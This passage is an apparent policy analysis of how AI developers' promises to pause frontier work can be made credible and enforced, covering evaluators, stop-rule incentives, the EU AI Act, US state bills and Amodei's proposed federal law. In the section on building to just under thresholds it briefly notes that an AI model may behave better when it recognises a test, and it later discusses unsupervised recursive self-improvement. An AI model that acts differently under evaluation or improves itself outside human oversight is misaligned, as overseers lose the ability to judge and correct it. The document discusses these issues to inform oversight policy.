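Outside evaluators could check much of this. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. With similar access, it could compare planning documents with computing records. This comparison would be more convincing if a developer gave evaluators its training schedule before deciding on any delay, so that the developer could not invent an original date afterwards.

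Secrecy also makes a genuine stop less useful. If B cannot tell A's pause from a gap between training runs, B has no reason to pause in return.

### Ways to make the promise binding

A developer could rely on its reputation alone to back a promise to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an example of reputation influencing companies. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. This gives a company a good reason to adopt safety measures that recruits can see, but much less reason to keep a promise when breaking it could bring market leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and describing a $30 trillion market to investors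 while its chief executive called for a slower pace.

Other devices add something beyond reputation:

| Device | What a breach leads to | Who can release the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Fines or orders to stop | Legislators or a regulator | Slow to pass, and limited to one jurisdiction |
| Contract | Damages or a lost deposit | The other party | The other party may agree to cancel |
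| Outside evaluators | Exposure | The developer, if access is voluntary | No power to stop the work |
| Mutual commitment | Competitors start again too | Any participant that leaves | Hard to verify, and may break competition law |

Law is the strongest way to make a promise to stop believable because it can bind competitors at the same time and no developer can repeal it alone. In the two-developer game, a penalty greater than 1 for continuing makes stopping the better choice whatever the other developer does. If the authorities catch only one breach in ten, the penalty has to be greater than 10, so a law also needs good monitoring. Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. Democratic congressman Greg Casar replied to Amodei's November essay that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams'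 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

A contract would be faster. A developer could deposit a large sum with an independent foundation and lose it if it resumed training before a named reviewer confirmed that the exit condition had been met. The other party should have nothing to gain from releasing the developer from the contract. A customer waiting for the new model would be a poor choice, because both sides would want to cancel. The deposit would also have to be enormous to deter the developer, given the value of leading the industry. If the exit condition were vague, the parties would be left arguing in court while the model was already running.

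Evaluators mainly increase *q*, the chance of discovering a breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the key step for verifying any promise to slow down is to give evaluators employee-like access, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. He is right about enforcement, but penalties are of little use unless someone can see the breach, so the two measures work better together.

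Anthropic's policy requires little outside checking. A yearly review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

A mutual commitment comes closest to the repeated game, but competing companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. By November, the risk had prompted a legal guide, Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026). Governments could remove much of this problem by permitting narrow safety agreements and supervising them. Without that permission, companies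 may avoid sharing the information they would need to check whether the others had stopped.

### Amodei's condition for stopping

In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

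His view of slowing down has changed with the evidence. In September he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thinks an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, so the company will accept some delay even when no rule requires it.

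The promise to stop is much harder to assess. Its trigger is a belief held by Anthropic's leaders, and Amodei gives no test for when they should adopt it, such as an experimental result, a number of failed safeguards or a level of risk. He also doesn't say who would decide, or whether "stop" covers internal use as well as training. The 2023 commitment was ambiguous in practice, but outsiders could at least compare a model's capabilities with a written threshold and ask whether the safeguards were ready.

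The missing number matters because people can disagree widely about what "safely" means. The commenter who offered the 80 percent example also said that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at around 15 to 25 percent. If that is right, a risk of that size has not made Anthropic stop, and an outsider cannot tell whether a 40 percent risk would.

Amodei's wording also doesn't cover the more likely case, in which Anthropic still believes that someone could build AI safely given enough time but doubts that anyone can at the current pace. His stated condition would not require a stop then, because he would still believe that safe AI was possible.

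Anthropic's leaders would also have to conclude that their company's main work could not be done safely at the point when they had the most to lose by stopping. Even if they are sincere now, they may then find reasons to wait for more evidence. Anthropic could reduce that danger by stating in advance which findings would change its mind and asking people with no financial stake to judge whether they had appeared.

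## How a hard stop rule changes what developers test, report and build

A law can bind a developer that no longer wants to keep its promise, but the developer usually still runs the tests that decide whether the law applies. A halt can mean losing a very valuable product, so a strict rule gives the developer a reason to avoid both the danger and the finding that would trigger a halt.

### When thorough testing pays

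Suppose a model is over the line with probability 0.5. Thorough tests would detect this 90 percent of the time, and cursory tests 30 percent. If the tests catch the model, complying with the rule costs the developer K. If they miss it, the developer faces an expected sanction of F, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone later discovers the crossing. The expected costs are:

- thorough tests: 0.5 × (0.9K + 0.1F) = 0.45K + 0.05F
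- cursory tests: 0.5 × (0.3K + 0.7F) = 0.15K + 0.35F

Apart from the cost of the tests themselves, thorough testing is cheaper only if F is greater than K. This holds for any probability above zero and any pair of tests in which the thorough one detects more.

The table compares a rule that requires safeguards costing $10 million with one that requires a halt costing $100 million.

| Rule requires | Expected sanction | Cost with thorough tests | Cost with cursory tests | Cheaper choice |
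|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ($10m) | $50m | $7m | $19m | Thorough |
| Halt ($100m) | $50m | $47.5m | $32.5m | Cursory |
| Halt ($100m) | $150m | $52.5m | $67.5m | Thorough |

A sanction large enough to make thorough testing worthwhile under a safeguard threshold can be far too small when crossing the threshold requires a halt. If a halt costs ten times as much as safeguards, the sanction must be ten times larger. If only one in ten missed crossings is ever discovered, the penalty for evading a $100 million halt must exceed $1 billion.

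A regulator could penalise poor testing directly. With the $100 million halt and the $50 million expected sanction, a fine of just over $15 million would be enough to deter cursory testing, provided the regulator always noticed it. The regulator could also act sooner, because an inspector can judge a test plan before release, whereas a disaster might be the first sign of a missed crossing.

Lawsuits make it more expensive for developers to miss a danger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the attorney general cited 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such suits could also discourage developers from keeping detailed records of their own failures.

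Developers may cut testing short even if no rule threatens a halt. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without "hard constraints", a company could easily convince itself that it had to do less testing to keep up with its rivals. His point supports a hard rule, but the rule has to cover how developers test as well as when they stop.

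A rule that requires developers to stop by default until a model passes safety tests removes the incentive to avoid testing, but it gives them a reason to choose tests that the model is likely to pass.

### Reading an unclear result as a pass

Vague thresholds make it easier for a developer to reach a convenient conclusion. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's early framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. The more a developer would lose by halting, the stronger its reason to prefer the reading that lets it continue.

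METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, for reasons including the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The review does not show that Anthropic acted in bad faith, since people can read weak evidence too favourably without meaning to.

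A harder case followed in November, involving the threshold in Anthropic's policy for a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions. He said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

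The policy's test covers more than benchmark scores. Even if it used only scores, the result would depend on which figure counted, because Anthropic would be just under a limit of two on the central estimate but well over it at the top of the interval. A rule that specified in advance which figure to use would leave much less room for argument.

### Building to just under the line

People respond strongly to sharp cut-offs in other fields. Until December 2014, a buyer in the UK paid 1 percent tax on a home costing £250,000, but 3 percent of the whole price if it cost a pound more. That pound added about £5,000 to the tax bill. *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes* (Best and Kleven, 2018) found that UK property sales from 2004 to 2012 bunched just below cut-offs like this one, with a gap just above.

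An AI developer could stay below a capability line by removing hazardous material from its training data or ending training early. If this makes the model less dangerous, the rule has worked. But a developer can also lower the test score without reducing the danger by the same amount.

Carmakers have built cars that do better in official emissions tests than on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (International Council on Clean Transportation, 2016) found that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars grew from about 9 percent in 2001 to 42 percent in 2015. Volkswagen also installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised the official test and lowered emissions during it. US regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. An AI model can likewise behave better when it recognises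 a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

Researchers cannot yet look for bunching among frontier models the way Best and Kleven did with house sales, because there are only a few such models each year and developers keep changing their thresholds. The evidence from taxes and cars makes the incentive plausible but does not show how large the effect would be in AI.

A developer could also split a capability between several models that each stay below the line, then connect them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single-agent systems on a test involving software vulnerabilities. A rule that covers one model at a time would miss that improvement. Testers would have to examine the combined system, which is harder. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test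 if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become more variable with each step from a model to a system to a group of agents.

### Moving work out of sight or ahead of the rule

A rule that applies only at release gives a developer another reason to keep its best model for internal use. In interviews by Field and colleagues, 12 researchers said that companies might keep models capable of AI research to themselves to preserve a competitive advantage, and ten said that computing power was too scarce to share with customers. Ten also mentioned financial pressure to release, since companies need revenue to satisfy investors. A release ban would weaken that pressure because the developer could no longer earn revenue by releasing the model.

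Outsiders can misjudge the pace of development when they don't know about unreleased models. METR's November estimate drew on Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October but had not been released. As thezvi points out, someone who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A rule therefore has to cover internal models if regulators are to learn in time that a model has crossed a threshold.

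Developers can also avoid a rule by training the model in a country without one. Building a new data centre takes a long time, but a developer can rent an existing one. It is still mostly a prediction that frontier AI developers will do this. Governments could weaken the incentive by applying the same rule to every model used in their market, wherever the developer trained it.

Announcing a ban in advance gives developers a reason to finish their models before it starts. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, where landowners risked logging restrictions if endangered woodpeckers settled on their land. Owners of plots closer to the birds were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. An AI ban that exempted existing models would create a similar rush and probably leave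 less time for testing. Legislators could reduce the rush by applying the ban to existing models too.

Developers can also keep buying chips during a pause in training. A company that doubled its stock every year would end a two-year pause with four times as much computing power. If better algorithms also doubled what it could do with each chip every year, its effective computing power would grow sixteenfold. Its next model might then pass several levels of capability at once, and researchers would have no chance to study the levels in between. A compute limit that rises slowly after the pause would reduce the jump.

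### Safeguards that only look adequate

A developer has less reason to hide a dangerous capability under a safeguard threshold than under a hard stop rule, because it can still release the model. But it gains by persuading reviewers that its safeguards work. Suppose adequate safeguards cost $10 million, and safeguards just good enough to pass review cost $2 million. The adequate safeguards save the developer money only if they reduce the expected sanction for a later failure by more than $8 million.

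If failing a review means a $100 million halt, a company has a strong reason to put its effort into passing. It might train its filters on the attacks a red team used last time. The filters would then do well against those attacks but might not stop new ones. Reviewers can make this kind of preparation harder by bringing in a new red team and keeping its methods secret until the test.

Developers seem more willing to assume that a model has crossed a line when the required response is manageable. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model required them. OpenAI only partly applied its halt clause when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The difference may be due to how demanding each response was, but two cases are too few to show this, and the companies and models also differed in other ways.

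The blogger thezvi worries that a developer could game almost any required risk report. The blogger's example is Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, in effect producing one document for the law and another "for real". If only one document is legally enforceable, a company has a reason to make its firmest promises in the other.

### Matching the remedy to the incentive

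| Incentive | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test less thoroughly | Outside testers choose some of the tests | The developer controls their access |
| Read unclear results as a pass | An outside reviewer decides, using a figure set in advance | The reviewer may want to be hired again |
| Build to just under the line | Early-warning line with a margin | Nobody may know how wide the margin should be |
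| Split a capability | Test the combined system | There are many possible combinations |
| Hide the work | Embedded evaluators and whistleblower protection | Both depend on who may speak and publish |
| Avoid an expensive halt | Graduated responses | A permanent stop is still a large final step |
| Make safeguards look adequate | Unannounced attacks by a new red team | Real attackers may have more time |

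Outside tests work best when the developer cannot choose the conditions. Engineers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by using portable instruments to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The official laboratory test had missed this because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test involved.

The engineers could get a car without asking Volkswagen, but AI evaluators need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. NPR reports that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for their work. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

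An early-warning threshold makes the consequences of a positive result less severe for the developer. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is set below the critical capability level. It thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Google could report the result without having to withdraw the model. If developers start building models to stay just below the alert threshold, that does less harm than building them to stay just below the critical level, provided the gap between the two is wide enough.

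Newman and colleagues welcomed Google's disclosure but objected that the company alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They recommend that governments, academics and civil society help set thresholds, with margins that allow for uncertainty. Pistillo also proposes that standards bodies define "precursory capabilities", the component skills that a model needs before it can do something highly dangerous. Developers would then watch for the same signs, and outsiders could compare their results.

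Graduated responses spread the cost of a halt over several smaller steps. In the testing example, a $100 million halt could become four steps costing $25 million each, such as tighter internal access, a delayed release, a pause in some training and then a full halt. An expected sanction of $50 million for missing a step would exceed the cost of that step, making thorough tests worthwhile at every stage. This helps less with an absolute red line, because the developer still loses the model for good at the last step.

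### How far companies have carried out the 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give evaluators embedded in the company employee-like access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The accord contains a looser pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

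Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture is a large company with many clients, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

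On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

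OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors followed a month later. The table compares some of the terms.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Specific questions agreed with each assessor |
| Internal systems | Broadly the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records; no access to Slack, the internal messaging service |
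| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo and Transluce may speak to approved staff |
| Publication | No prior approval; redactions in limited categories | Apollo may publish with redactions; Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

The OpenAI terms fall well short of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the research team. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what an outsider most needs to know about a stop rule. A further assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may come closer because it would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

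OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That is a fair defence of a first pilot, but Altman had already promised more.

Even evaluators with generous access may not be able to publish all their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to take much of the analysis on trust. METR did the work under an earlier agreement, so the report provides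 little evidence of how well the new arrangement will work.

Evaluators also need enough time. METR and Redwood Research had only six days on site to investigate OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A developer could therefore give evaluators every file they ask for but too little time to find the important one.

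### Whether employees can speak freely

Employees may know about a skipped test or an abandoned experiment that no evaluator would think to ask about. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear could discourage disclosures whichever account is right.

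Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This makes it very hard for the employee to raise a concern in confidence. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is one of the rights that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

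Whistleblower protection would be more useful if it covered employees' private conversations with evaluators, including conversations with employees who are not on the approved list. The developer could still punish employees for leaking model weights or customer data, but not for telling an evaluator that a test had gone badly and nobody had recorded it.

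## Prohibitions and risk-management duties in AI law

Evaluators and employees can expose a developer that ignores a stop rule, but they cannot force it to stop. Legislators can give a regulator that power. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the best example because it contains both prohibitions and duties to manage risk.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which the table paraphrases.

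| Prohibited practice | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social situation | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | Only if they suffer disproportionate treatment, or bad treatment in an unrelated context |
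| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are allowed |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, beliefs or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data is allowed |
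| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three purposes are allowed |
| Making intimate images of identifiable people without consent (new) | Suppliers may sell a general-purpose system with adequate safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material (new) | The same, plus a defence under national law |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act mostly bans uses of AI rather than levels of capability. A company may train a model that reads emotions very accurately, and a hospital may use it on patients, but an employer may not use it to watch staff for signs of boredom. Article 5 covers selling a system, putting it into service and using it, but not training it. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 5 does not address several of the most frequently proposed red lines, including autonomous weapons.

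The ban on scraping is the closest to an absolute red line. A company that collects faces indiscriminately from the internet for a recognition database breaks the law however well it protects the database. Police, by contrast, may use live identification to search for specific victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is refused.

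A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* gives a maximum of €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of most other duties in the Act. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore pay up to €3.5 billion for a prohibited practice and €1.5 billion for failing to manage a risk.

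### A prohibition with a safeguard test inside it

The two bans added in 2026 are listed as prohibited practices, but for many products they work as safeguard thresholds. A supplier may not sell a system intended to produce the banned images. Nor may it sell one whose design or capabilities make such images foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, unless "reasonable and adequate" safeguards reliably prevent them. The supplier must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

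Suppose one company sells an app that removes people's clothes in photographs, and another sells a general image generator. Better filters cannot make the app lawful, because its purpose is to produce banned images. The second company must keep its generator off the market as long as users can easily produce such images with it, but it can sell the same model once its filters work.

The law firm Paul, Weiss lists safeguards that the amending law discusses, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking prompts and outputs. It also notes that regulators in the EU, Ireland and the UK have opened investigations into AI-generated sexual images, including those made with the Grok tool on X. Neither the list nor the statutory text specifies an acceptable failure rate, so regulators could disagree about whether a filter that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 is reliable.

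### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them to a level it judges acceptable. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling the system.

By default, the product stays off the market until the provider has shown through an assessment that the product complies. But for most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A national authority can also let a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life or public security, while the assessment continues.

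These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, explains that the EU delayed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the Commission had proposed starting the duties six or 12 months after it confirmed that the necessary technical standards and compliance tools were available. The Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates.

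Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent an indefinite delay if nobody finishes the standards. But the duties may then start before companies have a settled way to meet them. Any stop rule involves the same choice between a calendar date, which is certain, and a condition, which fits the facts better but leaves room for argument about whether it has been met.

### When the Code of Practice says not to proceed

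A third set of rules covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not specify a level of danger at which providers must stop.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the Commission in July 2025, comes much closer to a stop rule. A developer that signs its safety chapter must define risk tiers for its models, based mainly on capability, and decide what would make each risk acceptable, with a safety margin. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must address them before continuing. It can add safeguards and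 reassess the model, restrict access, or withdraw the model.

In the four-part description, the trigger is met when the developer does not find the risk acceptable, and the exit condition is met when it later does. The developer makes both decisions under criteria it wrote. This arrangement goes further than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because the Commission can examine the criteria and the evidence. A lenient threshold could still pass if the Commission did not challenge it.

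Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. If a signatory breaks the Code, that can be evidence that it has failed in its duties under Article 55, but it is not an offence in itself.

### How the Commission can restrict a model

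The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including the source code. Under *Article 93*, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission may then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

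Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine alone may not be enough to make a company comply if withdrawing a model would cost it more.

The conditions in Article 93 for requesting safeguards or withdrawing a model are loosely drafted. The Commission may request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawing a model does not repeat that condition, so its only express test is that the measure must be "necessary and appropriate". The article also does not specify when a withdrawn model may return. If a provider offers to put safeguards in place, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter without restricting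 the model.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A larger gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. As a result, the Commission can take a released model off the market, but Article 93 gives it no clear power to stop a training run or end internal use of a model the developer never intends to sell. The Code covers development, but only for companies that chose to sign it.

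### From a ban on deployment to disclosure

Two American bills would have prohibited deployment at a stated level of danger. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. A developer could not have released such a model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer would also have needed the ability to shut the model down completely before training began.

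Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar clause. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the clause. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure and largely follows California's SB 53 of 2025.

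| Text | Bar on deployment | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the training compute; 30% for repeat violations |
| RAISE Act, first version | Yes, at unreasonable risk | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations |
| SB 53 | None, but developers must follow their own published frameworks | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, final version | None, but developers must follow their own published frameworks | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

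Neither bar was an absolute red line. A safeguard that brought the risk down to a reasonable level would have made deployment lawful.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. In effect, this makes the safeguard thresholds that a developer chooses legally enforceable. If a developer has published a promise to halt at a certain capability and continues anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty.

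SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer can also leave its strictest promises out of the legal document, as OpenAI did with its instruction to halt at Critical. The penalty is too small to make a developer accept an expensive halt, though the publicity or a lawsuit might.

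### Vagueness, proof and exceptions

The term "unreasonable risk" in the two bills is vague, so a developer could not know for certain whether a release was lawful until a court ruled. A cautious company might hold back a safe model while a bolder one released a dangerous model. However, courts have long experience of deciding whether people took reasonable care, and the vague wording could cover a danger that no legislator had thought of. A compute limit is much clearer, but it is a less accurate measure of danger.

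Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than how a rule is worded. Suppose a model's biology tests are inconclusive. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, using evidence held mostly by the developer. Under a rule like the one for the EU's high-risk systems, the developer would have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable before it could sell the product. The developer would probably release the model under the RAISE Act rule and delay it under the EU-style rule.

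Someone also has to decide on exceptions. A legislature can write them into the statute, as the EU did for medical uses of emotion recognition. Exceptions made this way are public and hard to change. It can instead let a judge decide, as with police searches, which allows for individual circumstances but takes time. Letting the developer decide, as happened with Astra, is quickest, but the developer gains most from an exception.

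### Amodei's five principles for a federal law

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes a federal law with much stronger powers to stop work than either state law provides. The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table is based mainly on the accounts in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News.

| Principle | Trigger | Required response | Exit condition | Who decides |
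|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company starts training, internally using or releasing a new frontier model | Assess alignment, monitoring and security; disclose serious incidents | None, as nothing stops | The company |
| Testing and auditing | A model poses an unacceptable risk to society | Officials may block its training, internal use or release | Not specified | Regulators, drawing on tests by an agency or licensed third parties |
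| Embedded evaluators | A company works at the frontier | Give outsiders employee-like access | None, as nothing stops | No decision to stop |
| Limit on self-improvement | A company has a much more capable new model | Keep the model out of work on the next frontier models; safety work may continue | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends the wait | A qualified agency |
| Pacing the frontier | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Officials may block its training or deployment | Safety and security catch up | A qualified agency |

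The principles on risk assessment and embedded evaluators are disclosure duties that would help officials decide when to stop a company. The testing principle would let officials stop work but does not state what would allow it to resume, so its strictness would depend on how Congress defined an unacceptable risk. The pacing principle is a safeguard threshold, and the wait is a temporary moratorium triggered by a capability. None of the five is an absolute red line, which fits Amodei's view that stopping AI development is undesirable.

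He prefers the capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. Diario TI reports that he names the US agency CAISSI as a body that could set them but doesn't propose any values. Officials would also have to decide how much safety "matches" each threshold, as OpenAI had to with Astra, and to block a training run they would have to rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

The proposal goes beyond what Anthropic asked for in June. The company's Advanced AI Framework called for testing like the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. It would have let the government block or reverse deployments that failed, whereas OpenAI's proposal from the same month would not have let its evaluator block anything, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By November, Amodei also wanted officials to be able to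 stop training and internal use, which would close the gap left by Article 93 in Europe.

The June framework specified more precisely which developers it would bind. The Decoder reports that it covered those that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

Two further conditions in the November essay are that states should be free to go further than the federal statute in most areas, and that complying with the statute should not protect a company from paying for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Quoting both passages, thezvi strongly agrees and argues that liability is vital but cannot make companies safe on its own.

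### How much the waiting period would slow

Amodei wants the wait because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He accepts AI as an aid to research but wants to prevent self-improvement in which no human takes part. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the waiting period to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

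To see when such a wait would matter, suppose each new generation takes *D* days of work with the latest model, and all progress stops for *W* days between generations. A developer can then complete 365/(*D* + *W*) generations a year.

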